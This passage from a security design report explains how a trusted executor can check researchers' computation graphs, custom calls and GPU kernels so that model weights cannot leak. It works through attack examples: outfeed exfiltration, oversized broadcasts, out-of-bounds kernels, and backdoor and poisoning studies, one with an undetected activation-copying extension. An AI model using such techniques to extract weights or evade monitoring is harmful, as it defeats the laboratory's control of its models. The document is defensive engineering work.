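| HLO | StableHLO's, plus internal compiler instructions | The same | None defined | Custom calls | The same |
| ATen, from `torch.export` | About 180, 2,000 or 3,000, depending on the level | A file-mapping operator in the larger sets | Yes, through that operator | Operators from other libraries | Run untrusted models in a sandbox |
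| TorchScript | PyTorch's operators, plus a small programming language | Files | Yes | Custom operators and classes | Treat like executable code from an unknown source |
| ONNX | About 200 | None for files or networks | Yes, for stored tensors | Custom operators | Treats file paths that escape the model's folder as vulnerabilities |

The position given for StableHLO and HLO comes from TensorFlow's policy, which covers compilation with XLA and JAX. The policy states that compilation "should be safe", which is weaker than a guarantee, and it excludes some of the compiler's testing and debugging tools. It doesn't claim that running the compiled graph is safe.

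Every format in the table has an extension point that lets a graph name a function outside the standard set. In StableHLO this is `custom_call`, which passes tensors to a separately written handler. The checker should refuse `custom_call` by default.

#### PyTorch's formats

A laboratory that works mainly in PyTorch could accept ATen graphs, restricted to the set of about 180 operators. The executor has to enforce that restriction itself, because PyTorch's conversion to the smaller set simplifies complicated operators where it can but may leave others in the graph. ATen operators outside the set include `from_file`, which maps a file on disk into a tensor and, with a certain setting, writes changes back to the file.

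The executor would also need its own parser. PyTorch's main saving methods rely on pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*). PyTorch's `weights_only` option restricts pickle to tensors and simple types.

PyTorch's `weights_only=True` option is meant to stop a file from running code when `torch.load` opens it, but a vulnerability disclosed in April 2025 (CVE-2025-32434) let malicious files bypass it. When `torch.load` received an archive in TorchScript, PyTorch's older format for saving a program with its weights, it passed the file to a different loader that didn't apply the restriction. The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.1. From version 2.6, `torch.load` refuses to open TorchScript archives with `weights_only=True`. A trusted executor should avoid this problem by having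 one parser for one format and never choosing a loader based on what a file appears to contain.

#### ONNX and external data

ONNX has a compact set of operators, and Digregorio and colleagues class it as one of the more security-oriented formats because a model can use only predefined operations. Its main weakness for this purpose is how it stores large tensors. ONNX uses the Protocol Buffers encoding, which can't handle files above two gigabytes, so a large model keeps its weights in separate files, and the graph contains the path to each one.

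A hostile graph could give the path to some other file. If the executor opened that file, it would load the contents as a tensor, which the graph could then return as a result. The ONNX project has tried to confine these paths to the model's own folder, but versions before 1.13.0 allowed a path to point outside it (CVE-2022-25882), and a way around the fix worked in versions up to 1.15.0 (CVE-2024-27318).

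A graph interface doesn't need external files. The request can include small tensors directly, and large ones can stay in the executor, where the graph refers to them by weight handles. The checker can therefore reject every external path without deciding which are safe.

A data format doesn't guarantee a safe loader. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in tools advertised as loading complete models securely, and each allowed arbitrary code execution. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a high-level library for TensorFlow. Keras describes a model in JSON, a plain text format that can't execute anything, but the program that reads the file can still turn names in it into running code.

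#### Input and output in HLO

StableHLO also has some input and output operations. `infeed` reads data from a queue the host machine fills, and `outfeed` writes data to a queue the host reads. `send` and `recv` move tensors between separate computations or between the chip and the host. According to OpenXLA's description of the operations, end users are not meant to write `send` and its variants by hand.

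None of these operations can open a file or choose a network address by itself. What happens to the data depends on the program at the other end. If a background task in the executor copied the outfeed queue into a log that researchers could read, a graph could send out weights without counting against the output budget. If nothing emptied the queue, the job might hang. Ordinary graphs can return their results as outputs, so a checker can refuse all four operations without losing much.

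Choosing HLO would mean excluding more instructions. OpenXLA's *operation semantics* notes that some instructions exist only in HLO, such as the two halves into which the compiler splits an `all_gather`. The compiler creates these for its own use, so a front end does not need to send them.

On these grounds, StableHLO is the best of the formats in the table. JAX already produces it, and a front-end translator can convert PyTorch graphs into it. The translator can stay outside the trusted code base because the executor checks its output.

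### The checker, step by step

The checker receives the graph as bytes and either rejects it or produces a new graph for the compiler. It runs before the executor attaches any weights, so it can give the full reason for every rejection without revealing anything about the weights.

The parser should run in a process with no weights, no network access, and limits on time and memory. StableHLO graphs use the syntax of MLIR, a large compiler toolkit, and an attacker may know of a memory error in its parser. An attacker who took over the process would find no weights there but could still control the parser's output, so the next step has to treat that output as hostile too. The output is easiest to read safely if it is a simple list of operations, inputs and settings.

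The checker rewrites each graph into one canonical form. It builds a new graph from the parts it recognizes, using a single version of StableHLO, and follows fixed rules for naming values and ordering settings. OpenXLA describes StableHLO as backward compatible, so converting older graphs should be manageable. The compiler receives only the new graph, never the original bytes, so an attacker can't exploit differences in how two programs read the same file.

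Each StableHLO operation states the types of its inputs and outputs, including their shapes, although according to OpenXLA's specification these can nearly always be inferred from the rest of the graph. If the checker relied on the stated shape and the compiler used the real one, a graph could pass the size check and still exceed the limit. The checker should calculate every shape itself and reject the graph if a stated shape differs.

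Real programs also contain attributes that the specification doesn't define. OpenXLA lists five, covering memory layout, sharding (how to split a tensor across chips), outputs that reuse an input's memory, source-code locations, and extra settings from the framework (`mhlo.frontend_attributes`). The checker can delete the source locations. If a job needs sharding or memory reuse, the executor should write those attributes itself after checking the request. It should drop the framework's extra settings, since later compiler stages may act on them.

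A graph's operations and settings should be compared with an allowlist, and TensorFlow's *hlo ops* reference is a useful starting point for writing one. It lists each operation's effects on memory, and the entry for `abs`, which takes absolute values, declares none. Compiler developers wrote these declarations to specify which operations the compiler could move or delete, not as a security review, so someone still has to check each operation before adding it to the allowlist.

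Some settings are promises that the compiler doesn't verify. `scatter`, which writes values into chosen positions of a tensor, has a setting called `unique_indices`. If it is true, XLA may assume that no two writes go to the same position and use a faster method. If two writes do go to the same position, OpenXLA leaves the result up to the implementation. The checker should set `unique_indices` to false, along with a similar setting that promises the indices are in order, although some graphs will run more slowly as a result.

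The same rules have to apply inside operations that contain their own functions, such as `reduce`, `sort`, `if` and `while`. Otherwise an attacker could put a forbidden operation in the body of a loop.

The checker should bound sizes and loops, because a short graph can require enormous resources. For example, one line can copy a single number into a million-by-million table, which takes four terabytes in 32-bit numbers. The checker multiplies the dimensions of every tensor, using arithmetic that can't overflow, and applies limits to each tensor and to the whole graph. StableHLO also allows unknown dimensions, written as question marks. The simplest rule is to refuse them, and the alternative is to require an upper bound for each one.

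The checker can add a counter to the condition of a `while` loop so that the loop stops after a fixed number of rounds. However, the round counts multiply when loops are nested. With three loops of 10,000 rounds, one inside another, the innermost body runs a trillion times. The whole job therefore still needs a time limit.

**Restricting communication between devices.** Training a large model requires collective operations, such as `all_reduce`, which sums a tensor across many chips. In HLO, each collective lists the groups of chips that take part. It may also have a channel number, which allows separately compiled programs to communicate. A client that could freely choose the groups and channel numbers might, in principle, exchange data with another user's job.

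A collective can also freeze a job. If one chip reaches an `all_reduce` more times than the others, it waits forever. This can happen when the `all_reduce` is inside a loop that runs a different number of times on different chips.

The executor should choose the groups and channel numbers for collectives itself. For many experiments it need not accept collectives in the graph, because the researcher can write the graph as though for a single chip and request a way to split the tensors, and XLA then inserts the communication. Researchers who study how to distribute training would still need a wider set of permitted operations.

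**The executor should discard the client's compile options.** Compilers accept options alongside the graph, and some of XLA's options make it write files. `xla_dump_to` sets the directory where XLA saves intermediate versions of the program. If `xla_dump_hlo_snapshots` is also on, XLA saves the program and its inputs each time the program runs, and in the executor those inputs include the weights. `xla_gpu_dump_autotune_results_to` makes XLA write the results of its speed tests to a file, and a matching option loads such results from a file.

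Developers use these options to diagnose slow or incorrect programs, and the XLA documentation in TensorFlow's repository has separate pages on dumps and saved speed tests. The executor should ignore any options the client sends and use a configuration that the laboratory has fixed. If researchers need a choice, such as between two levels of numerical precision, the interface can offer it as a separate named setting.

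### Checking the example

The `mean_loss` graph from the first section passes all six steps. It has eleven operations of eight kinds, including `constant`, `dot_general` and `log`, plus an `add` inside each `reduce`. They all do ordinary arithmetic or rearrange numbers. The graph's inputs take up about 2.2 million bytes, most of them for W, and its intermediate results take up less than 800,000. It has no loops or communication between chips, and it returns a single four-byte number.

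Now suppose an attacker adds these lines before the `return`:

```mlir
  %tok  = stablehlo.after_all : !stablehlo.token
  %sent = "stablehlo.outfeed"(%W, %tok)
          : (tensor<512x1000xf32>, !stablehlo.token) -> !stablehlo.token
  %big  = stablehlo.broadcast_in_dim %zero, dims = []
          : (tensor<f32>) -> tensor<1000000x1000000xf32>
```

The attacker also sends two compile options with the graph, setting `xla_dump_to` to a shared folder and turning on `xla_dump_hlo_snapshots`. The function still returns only the loss, so a program that checked only the declared output would count four bytes.

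The allowlist rejects `outfeed`, which would have put all 2,048,000 bytes of W in the host's queue. The checker can reject it without determining whether anything reads that queue. The allowlist also rejects `after_all`, which creates the token that `outfeed` requires and has no use in a graph without such operations. It would also reject a `custom_call` in the same place.

The allowlist permits `broadcast_in_dim`, which the original graph uses to prepare for its division. The checker rejects this use of it because the result would need four terabytes, which is over the size limit. An optimising compiler might have deleted this line, since nothing uses `%big`, but the checker shouldn't rely on that.

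The checker discards the compile options without examining them, so the compiler never receives the folder name and no snapshot of W reaches the disk. Refusing the request would be unnecessarily strict, because ordinary front-end software often sends options by default. But if a graph contains a forbidden operation, the checker should refuse the whole graph. If it only deleted the operation, an honest researcher might get results from a calculation they hadn't written.

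If the attacker removes the extra lines, the canonical form is the same as the original graph's, and the executor can reuse the program it has already compiled. The first section's attack, which reads out rows of W, would also pass all of these checks.

### Approving operations or whole graphs

An allowlist doesn't prevent sabotage either, because ordinary arithmetic can damage a model. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) demonstrates this with an attacker who could change only the code that computes the loss during training. The attacker never saw the training data or the finished model.

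The malicious code copies each batch, alters the copies, for instance by changing one pixel in every image, and gives them labels the attacker chose. It then adds a second loss that rewards the model for predicting those labels, and balances the two losses so that the model still does its main job well. A StableHLO graph could express every step using only permitted operations.

The attack changes the graph, because computing the second loss requires an extra pass through the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed having an expert inspect the correct graph once and sign it. The training system would then compare the actual graph with the signed one at every iteration and require an exact match. Occasional checks wouldn't be enough, since the attack can succeed even if its code runs in only some iterations. Counting the loss functions wouldn't work either, because the attacker's code can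 compute a loss without calling one.

They acknowledged that an attacker might evade the check by updating the model without changing the graph, though they knew of no efficient way to do so. In their setting, the attacker's Python runs in the training process, and the graph is a record of what it did. The graph interface would close this gap because a trusted executor runs only the graph, so the program that passes the comparison is the one that updates the weights. An attacker who controlled the front end could still send poisoned training data through an approved graph.

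Exact approval brings back the signing delay that the interface was meant to remove. The expert would also have to understand the graph they were signing. The graph for training a large language model is far bigger than the one for ResNet18, the 18-layer image model that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used to illustrate their check.

A laboratory could reserve exact approval for graphs that change an important stored model. Researchers could run anything on the allowlist if it only read the weights or updated a temporary copy that nobody would deploy. For approved training graphs, the learning rate and similar numbers could be inputs with permitted ranges, so researchers could change them within those ranges without another review. The canonical form makes it practical to compare a submitted graph with an approved one, because renaming a value or moving a line in the Python file no longer makes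 the graph look different.

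## Custom operations and calls back into host code

The checker rejects `custom_call` by default, but many ordinary JAX programs contain it. JAX uses custom calls for some linear algebra and to mark how a tensor should be split across chips. A laboratory would lose these features by rejecting every custom call, but accepting them all would let a graph start native code in the process that holds the weights.

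### How an XLA custom call works

The graph only describes a custom call. The code that carries it out comes from a registry of functions in the runtime. A custom call on the logits from the earlier example might look like this:

```mlir
%r = "stablehlo.custom_call"(%logits) {
       call_target_name = "row_stats",
       backend_config   = { mode = 1 : i32, label = "layer-7" },
       api_version      = 4 : i32
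     } : (tensor<32x1000xf32>) -> tensor<32xf32>
```

`row_stats` is the function to call, `%logits` is its operand, and `backend_config` holds its settings. The last line gives the types of the input and the result. The node does not define what `row_stats` computes.

OpenXLA's *XLA Custom Calls* describes the mechanism, which works as follows:

1. A developer writes the function in C++ and registers it under a name and a platform, such as `Host` for the CPU or `CUDA` for NVIDIA GPUs.
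2. XLA compiles the rest of the graph and sets aside memory for the call's results.
3. To carry out the call, the runtime finds the function in the registry and passes it pointers to the tensors, along with the settings. The format for this is XLA's foreign function interface, a set of C interfaces for calling outside code.
4. The function writes its results directly into the memory that XLA set aside, then returns success or an error.

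The function for a GPU call still runs on the CPU. It normally queues work for the GPU, but OpenXLA points out that it could do something else, such as call another library. The interface doesn't sandbox the function, so it can do whatever the executor's process can do, including opening files and reading other tensors.

### Installed code and new code

If a graph contains only a function's name, it can call only functions that the executor already has. A call to `row_stats` fails if nobody has registered that function. The laboratory can list and review the installed functions.

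The risk is much greater if the graph or the client can supply new code, because the attacker then decides what runs. A graph can supply code when a call's settings contain a program, as they do for kernels written in Pallas, JAX's language for accelerator code. A client can supply it if the executor accepts uploaded libraries or Python functions. The executor should not accept requests to add functions. A researcher who needs a new function should have to wait for the laboratory to test and sign it as part of the executor.

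JAX warns that a serialized export must be trusted input, because an export can run installed code just by naming it. Running one "may execute any custom call registered in the jaxlib", the package that contains JAX's compiled code.

The registry's contents depend on which packages the process has loaded. For example, JAX moved registration of most linear algebra functions from jaxlib to its main package. The registry may also contain functions that current programs don't use. JAX 0.4.38, released in December 2024, no longer generated calls to a group of old CPU functions. Their code stayed for another 180 days so that older exports would still run, according to the developer dfm in *Remove legacy CPU custom calls*.

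An executor should therefore record its registry at startup, block every function it doesn't need, and stop accepting registrations before it receives its first graph.

### Why JAX's list of targets isn't an allowlist

JAX normally won't export a program that uses a custom-call target outside an approved list. The list contains the custom calls that JAX's developers promise will work in an export on versions of JAX up to six months newer than the one that made it. Because the list covers only compatibility, it isn't the allowlist an executor needs.

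To add a target, a developer writes a test to check that old exports still work with it, but nobody has to examine how the function handles hostile inputs. The record of which targets have tests can also be wrong. The JAX commit *Remove cusolver_potrf_ffi from the list of covered backwards compatibility targets* corrected a list that wrongly included a GPU linear algebra function as tested.

JAX also applies the list during export, which runs on the untrusted front end. The person exporting can switch off the check for one target, or for all of them by passing `"ALL"`. JAX's documentation says the exported object records which checks were disabled, but an attacker can edit that record or write the StableHLO by hand, so the executor has to run its own check on the graph it receives.

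### Friendly functions with hostile inputs

An installed function may be dangerous even if its author was honest and careful. The author probably expected a framework such as JAX to call it with matching settings and tensor sizes, but a graph interface lets an attacker choose them.

OpenXLA's documentation has a teaching example that shows what can go wrong. Its GPU function adds a repeating list of 128 numbers, B, to a list of 2,048 numbers, C. It starts 2,048 GPU threads, each of which reads one position in C. An `assert` statement checks the sizes, but C++ developers often switch assertions off in release builds. If the executor used such a build, an attacker could send this:

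```mlir
%leak = "stablehlo.custom_call"(%zeros, %one) {
          call_target_name = "do_custom_call",
          api_version = 4 : i32
        } : (tensor<128xf32>, tensor<1xf32>) -> tensor<2048xf32>
```

The attacker passes 128 zeros as B and a single number as C. One thread reads that number, and the other 2,047 read whatever the GPU has stored after it. The function adds zero to those values and returns them. These 8,188 bytes could come from a model that the attacker has no permission to use. The result has the size declared in the graph, so a check on output size would pass.

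The CPU version could do more damage, because its loop runs for the length of C and writes past the end of the result's memory if the graph declares a shorter result. Attackers have long used such errors to take over a process. The function's assertion also doesn't check for an empty B, which would cause a division by zero and probably crash the executor.

This is demonstration code, so it isn't evidence that JAX's own functions have the same faults. XLA's interface can check element types and the number of dimensions automatically. It also has tools for checking each dimension's size and returning an error, but the function's author has to use them.

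The checker can work out the shape of a matrix multiplication's result from the shapes of its inputs, but StableHLO has no shape rule for `row_stats`. The laboratory would have to write one for every function it permits.

The settings need the same treatment. XLA can turn them into integers, text, structures or enumerations, which are sets of numbered choices. If a function offers choices 0 and 1, an attacker may send 7. A text setting might become part of a file name. Functions can also read options that the caller supplies with each run, separately from the graph. JAX exposes these through `execution_options`. A checker that examined only the graph would miss them, so the executor should set them itself.

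Leftover data is another risk. XLA functions don't allocate memory for their own results, so some declare an extra result only to get temporary working memory. Graphs normally ignore that result, but an attacker can write a graph that returns it, including any intermediate values the function left there. The laboratory should specify which results a graph may use, and the executor should clear the others.

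### Host callbacks

Host callbacks let a running graph call a Python function on the CPU. Researchers use them to print a tensor, save a statistic or run a NumPy function that JAX lacks. StableHLO can't contain the Python function, so the graph has to refer to it instead.

The identifier could be the function's address in memory, which works when the same process builds and runs the graph. But if an executor accepted addresses from clients, a malicious client could send any number, and the executor would call whatever was at that address as a function. This could crash the process or give the attacker control of it.

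An index into a table of functions is safer because the executor can reject an index that isn't in the table. A valid index might still call a function that someone registered for another purpose. JAX's export guide doesn't explain which kind of identifier its callbacks use, so a laboratory considering whether to allow callbacks would have to read the source code of the version it installs, and read it again after every update.

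In either case, the executor should refuse callbacks that arrive in a graph. The researcher's function exists only in the front end's process, so an address or index from there wouldn't locate it in the executor anyway. The checker's ban on `send` and `recv` also blocks callbacks that a framework can build from those operations without a custom call.

An executor should also refuse `call_tf_graph`, a feature of JAX's export format that lets an exported program call a TensorFlow graph. According to the guide, it has some specialised uses, but supporting it could reintroduce the TensorFlow operations that access files and networks, even when the outer graph is in StableHLO.

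### Custom operators in PyTorch and ONNX Runtime

A PyTorch library registers a custom operator under a name such as `mylib::row_stats`, and the captured graph contains that name. The program that runs the graph has to load the library, usually by importing a Python package or giving PyTorch the path to a library file.

ONNX Runtime works similarly. Each node contains an operator's name and its domain, a label that distinguishes one supplier's operators from another's. The application specifies which library implements the custom operators, and ONNX Runtime can't run the model unless that library is loaded.

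In ordinary use, a graph can't make either system load an operator library. A service built around them could still allow it, for example by installing the packages a model lists or reading library paths from a configuration file sent by the client. PyTorch can also compile a model into a shared library ahead of time, and loading that library runs the sender's code. An executor should have a fixed set of libraries and accept none from clients.

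A loaded library's access varies by runtime. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious extensions to machine-learning runtimes, found the broadest access in ONNX Runtime's training system, where an extension registered as a graph optimizer can read and change gradients and weights before each update. PyTorch code has to attach hooks, functions that run at set points, to reach the same data. A custom operator for TensorRT, NVIDIA's system for running trained models, receives only its own inputs.

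These differences affect what each system passes to the extension, but they don't restrict what native code can do, because it runs with the privileges of its process. Rahaman and colleagues note that a malicious extension could also open network connections, but they designed theirs to avoid this because monitoring software might detect the connections.

### Checking the program that finally runs

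After the checker approves a graph, the executor's compiler merges operations, computes constant parts in advance and substitutes faster routines. XLA's GPU compiler, for instance, replaces many matrix multiplications with custom calls to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. A graph that contained no custom calls when the checker approved it may therefore contain several when it runs.

Rahaman and colleagues showed how malicious code could hide at this stage. They built one block of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The block had a standard normalisation step after its attention layer and another after its feed-forward layer. They replaced the second normalisation step with a malicious version that had the same operator type, domain and weight attributes.

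Each time the malicious step ran, it copied the activations from the GPU to main memory and then computed the correct result. Rahaman and colleagues report that the output was identical to the last bit and that the copy caused no measurable delay. Someone who inspected the graph would have seen two normal operations.

This attack requires a malicious extension in the runtime, which a victim might install by mistaking it for a genuine package. An attacker who could only send graphs couldn't carry it out. The laboratory can reduce the risk by limiting the executor's dependencies and disabling unused extension interfaces, as Rahaman and colleagues recommend.

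The experiment also shows that checking operation names isn't enough, even in the final graph. After compilation, the executor should list every outside function the program will call and check each one against a separate allowlist. This allowlist can include cuBLAS calls generated by the compiler, which a client's graph may not contain. The executor should then confirm that the code registered for each name comes from a library file the laboratory has signed.

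Comparing the whole optimised graph with a known good copy would be useful, but no public collection of such copies exists. The optimised graph depends on the original graph, the runtime version, the optimisation settings and the hardware. A laboratory with one fixed executor and a few types of chip has fewer combinations to cover, and could keep its own known good copies for the graphs it runs often.

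Monitoring is a weaker defence. Rahaman and colleagues trained a detector on activation and timing summaries from 300 runs, half of them malicious, and it was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Five malware scanners also failed to identify the extension, but public scanning rules don't cover this kind of program. Hardware counters might reveal the extra copies to main memory, but it is not yet known whether they could do so reliably.

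A malicious extension could also help an attacker who otherwise controls only the front end. In another test, the extension searched training images for a faint pattern, repeated the images that contained it, and strengthened their effect on the model. With a single poisoned image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the success rate of a backdoor rose from 0.3% to 97.2%. A front end could send such an image as ordinary training data. The experiment used an 18-layer image classifier, so it doesn't show that the same method would work on a large language model.

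Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, tested three commercial compilers and found that official, unmodified versions could silently change a model's behavior in ways that might introduce a backdoor. A list of outside functions wouldn't reveal such a change. Running some of the same inputs on a separate system and comparing the outputs might, but the comparison has to allow for small numerical differences, and an attack could stay within that margin.

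### Which JAX programs fail without custom calls

The `mean_loss` example has no custom calls, and neither do many models made of matrix multiplications and simple functions. These JAX features do use them:

| Feature | Purpose of the custom call | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Some linear algebra, such as Cholesky decomposition on a GPU | Runs a specialised library | A standard operation, an iterative method or a reviewed function |
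| Sharding annotations | Mark how to split a tensor across chips | The executor writes its own annotations |
| Variable tensor sizes | Checks that sizes meet the program's assumptions | Fixed sizes, or a check by the executor |
| Pallas kernels | Deliver accelerator code | Ordinary operations, often slower |
| Host callbacks | Run Python | Return the values and run the Python on the front end |

Without the linear algebra calls, researchers would have trouble computing the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different inputs. Some optimizers also use matrix decompositions. Refusing sharding annotations would affect more people, because large models have to be split across chips.

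One of the calls for variable sizes, JAX's `shape_assertion`, could leak information about the weights. It takes an error message and integers to insert into the message. In JAX's own exports the integers come from tensor sizes, but an attacker could write a graph that tries to insert numbers calculated from the weights. If the executor allowed this and returned the message, those numbers would get out without counting against the output budget. The executor should return a fixed error code instead.

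### The choices and their costs

The simplest policy is to refuse all custom calls. The laboratory then has no outside functions to review for incoming graphs, but researchers lose every feature in the table unless they can write their programs another way. They can still write programs as though for a single chip and let XLA split them, but they have less control over how it splits intermediate tensors.

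The laboratory can recover more features by rewriting custom calls as ordinary operations. The checker can replace sharding annotations with its own, as it does for sharding attributes. StableHLO has a standard `cholesky` operation, which a translator on the front end can use in place of the custom call. Other calculations need a different algorithm. For example, this function finds the input direction that a matrix stretches most, using only multiplication, addition, division and square roots:

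```python
def top_direction(W, v, steps):
    def step(_, v):
        u = W.T @ (W @ v)
        return u / jnp.sqrt((u * u).sum())
    return jax.lax.fori_loop(0, steps, step, v)
```

The function starts from a random vector `v` and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix and its transpose. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values, each round multiplies the error by about (σ₂/σ₁)². Reducing the error by a factor of a million takes 66 rounds when σ₂ is 90% of σ₁, and about 690 when it is 99%. The function finds only one direction, whereas a library routine can find them all. Rewriting therefore takes more computing time and some of the researcher's effort, but adds nothing to the trusted code base.

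A laboratory could instead allowlist a few reviewed functions. Each entry would have to specify the platform, the settings and the permitted sizes. The entry for the function in OpenXLA's documentation would require two inputs of exactly 128 and 2,048 numbers, a result of exactly 2,048 numbers, and no settings. It would also fix the fields the compiler uses to determine whether the function has side effects and whether its result may reuse an input's memory.

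Reviewing the function itself is harder, because the reviewer has to examine its C++ code and any library it calls, and may not have that library's source code. The review also goes out of date as the code changes. JAX's developers aim to give a changed function a new name, and they wait three weeks before exports use that name by default. If the laboratory updates its executor less often than that, it should also delay updating JAX on the front end. The code behind an existing name can change too, so approval should apply to a particular build.

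A separate process could run the approved function with access only to the function's inputs, so an attacker who took over that process would not automatically gain access to the rest of the weights. Rahaman and colleagues argue that copying tensors across such a boundary would defeat the purpose of an accelerator. This objection is strong for an operation that runs in every layer, but an occasional decomposition of the example's weight matrix would require copying about two megabytes, which is probably acceptable.

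The executor can treat a host callback like a permitted graph break and let the front end run the Python function and send back the result. The researcher can still use any Python package, but each callback on the example's logits would use 128,000 bytes of the output budget. The chips may also sit idle until the result arrives. At 10 milliseconds per round trip, one callback in each of 80 layers would add 0.8 seconds to every step.

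This method suits callbacks that are infrequent and need little data. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model may write a program that earns a reward if it passes tests. The executor could return the program's text, and the front end could arrange to run the tests in a sandbox and send back a score. The laboratory would want to run that program away from the weights anyway.

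## Accelerator kernels carried inside a graph

A kernel is a program that runs on the accelerator, in many copies at once, each on its own piece of a tensor. Every graph ends up as kernels. When XLA merges several operations into a group, called a fusion, that group always becomes exactly one GPU kernel, according to OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview*.

Kernels are fairly safe when the executor's own compiler writes them from operations the checker has approved. The risk is much greater when a researcher writes the kernel and the graph carries it to the executor, because an allowlist of tensor operations doesn't cover the instructions inside it.

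### Why researchers write their own

According to JAX's *Pallas Design*, an HLO graph describes a calculation logically, and XLA decides how the chip carries it out. Kernel languages such as Pallas and Triton let a researcher make some of those decisions by hand.

A custom kernel helps when the researcher knows something the compiler can't infer. *Optimizing with Pallas kernels*, a guide for users of the open-source JAX training library MaxText, gives three examples. A kernel can divide a tensor into tiles that fit in fast memory, skip the empty parts of a mixture-of-experts calculation, or fetch the next tile while the chip multiplies the current one.

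AI agents in Google Cloud's *MaxKernel* tool now generate and tune Pallas kernels, so a laboratory may soon have far more new kernels than its security team can read.

### How a kernel travels in a graph

In XLA, an embedded kernel sits in the settings of a custom call. steeve (2025), in *[ROCm] Very slow Triton performance vs PyTorch for the same kernel*, posted a complete example while asking XLA's developers about a slow kernel. Shortened, the node looks like this:

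```
%out = bf16[256,32,128] custom-call(%query, %keys, %values, %blocks, %lengths, ...),
       custom_call_target="__gpu$xla.gpu.triton",
       backend_config={grid_x = 256, grid_y = 8, grid_z = 1,
                       ir = "module { tt.func public @paged_attn(...) { ... } }"}
```

The `ir` setting is a string containing the whole kernel in Triton's intermediate language. The grid settings make the GPU run 256 × 8 copies of the kernel. XLA compiles the string into GPU code and launches it.

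Other front ends package the kernel differently:

- For Google's TPU chips, JAX's *tpu_custom_call.py* (2023) encodes the kernel's bytecode as text and puts it in a field called `body`. When JAX prints the node's configuration, it replaces the kernel with `<omitted>` to save space, so a reviewer reading that printout wouldn't see the code.
- On GPUs, Pallas used to rely on Triton. bchetioui, in *Make Mosaic GPU the default lowering backend for Pallas on GPU*, switched the default to JAX's own kernel compiler, Mosaic GPU, and users now have to request Triton.
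- PyTorch's *Custom GPU Kernels via Triton* shows a researcher calling `triton_call` to turn a kernel into a payload, then adding a custom-call node that contains it.
- ejkernel's *triton call*, from a third-party library for JAX, puts compiled code in the node. For NVIDIA chips this is PTX, a low-level assembly language, and for AMD chips it is HSACO, a binary format.

In all of these, the target's name identifies the program that runs the kernel, not the kernel itself. If a laboratory put `tpu_custom_call` on its allowlist, it would therefore approve any TPU kernel.

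JAX's *Decouple compilation and initialization in Mosaic GPU custom call* describes a handler that compiles the kernel when the graph first runs, although the developers plan to move this step earlier. A hostile kernel would therefore reach a large compiler inside the process that holds the weights, even if the laboratory had put XLA's main compiler in a separate process.

The Triton kernel compiler loads plugin libraries from the paths in the `TRITON_PLUGIN_PATHS` environment variable, and these plugins can add, disable or replace compilation steps, as PyTorch's *triton plugin extensions* explains. An executor that uses Triton should start it with a fixed environment and no plugins.

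The chip company Tenstorrent uses a design closer to what an executor needs. In its *tt-lang integration in tt-xla*, the graph carries only a kernel's identifier and version, and the compiler looks up the code by calling a function through an embedded Python interpreter. A trusted executor could keep the identifier but look it up in a fixed table of signed kernels instead.

### Precompiled models

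Some formats can carry a whole compiled model. ONNX Runtime's `EPContext` node holds the output of a hardware vendor's compiler, either embedded in the node or in a separate file that the node gives the path to. Using a path creates the same problem as ONNX's external tensor files. Embedding the output is worse, because the checker would have to examine machine code.

NVIDIA's TensorRT saves a compiled model, called an engine, in a file called a plan. A plan contains GPU code and can also contain CPU code, such as plugin libraries. TensorRT won't load a plan with CPU code unless the application turns on `engine_host_code_allowed`. Turning it on means treating the plan as trusted, so an executor should never do this for a client's file. Leaving it off isn't enough protection, because the GPU code would still come from the client.

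The executor loses little speed by refusing every precompiled payload, because it can reuse the graphs it has compiled itself.

### What a pointer can reach

A GPU kernel usually receives pointers, which are the memory addresses where its tensors begin. It adds an offset to a pointer to find the number it wants. The kernel's author chooses the offset, as in this short hostile kernel in Triton:

```python
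@triton.jit
def peek(x_ptr, out_ptr, distance, N: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.arange(0, N)
    tl.store(out_ptr + i, tl.load(x_ptr + distance + i))
```

Suppose the graph declares an input tensor of one number and an output of 1,024 numbers. The kernel doesn't check the input's size. It adds `distance` to the input's address, reads 1,024 numbers from there, and copies them into the output. If the attacker adds `distance` to the output's address instead, the same few lines overwrite memory.

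The GPU's hardware stops a kernel from reading another process's memory, but it doesn't separate tensors within one process. By default, JAX reserves most of a GPU's memory in a single block and places its tensors there, so a kernel can read from one tensor into the next without causing a fault. In an executor, the neighbouring tensors could be the weights of a model the attacker has no handle to, another user's activations, or optimizer state.

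Unlike a kernel, a tensor operation can read only from its inputs. The shapes of a matrix multiplication's inputs determine exactly which numbers it reads. Even `gather`, which picks elements by positions calculated while the graph runs, stays inside its input, because StableHLO moves any out-of-range position to the nearest valid one. A compiler bug could let an operation read outside its inputs, but an attacker who supplies a kernel doesn't need a bug to do that.

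#### A real kernel that goes out of bounds

Kernels written without malice can go wrong in the same way, and the one steeve posted appears to. Its declared output holds 256 × 32 × 128 numbers, or 1,048,576. Each copy of the kernel finds where to write by multiplying its copy number, which runs from 0 to 255 along the first side of the grid, by 8,192. Copy 128 therefore starts exactly at the end of the output, and all later copies write beyond it.

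The cause is probably a confusion of units. The correct spacing is 8,192 bytes, but Triton counts in elements, and each element here takes two bytes. The declared shapes are all reasonable, so a checker that looked only at shapes would accept the graph.

The kernel has another weakness that correcting the spacing wouldn't fix. It performs paged attention, in which a model's stored keys and values sit in numbered blocks and a table lists the blocks that belong to each piece of text. The kernel reads a block number from the table, multiplies it by the block size and loads from that position. It checks that the position within the text is valid, but not that the block exists.

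An attacker who could supply only the input tensors could exploit this by setting a text's length to one token and putting a false block number in the table. Attention gives a lone token all the weight, so the result is normally an exact copy of the 128 values at the false location.

#### What the attacker gains

A kernel on the accelerator can't open a file or a network connection, so the numbers it reads have to leave through the graph's outputs, where the executor counts them against the output budget. An attacker who already has permission to compute with the whole model gains little by reading its weights through a kernel instead of using the one-hot trick from the first section.

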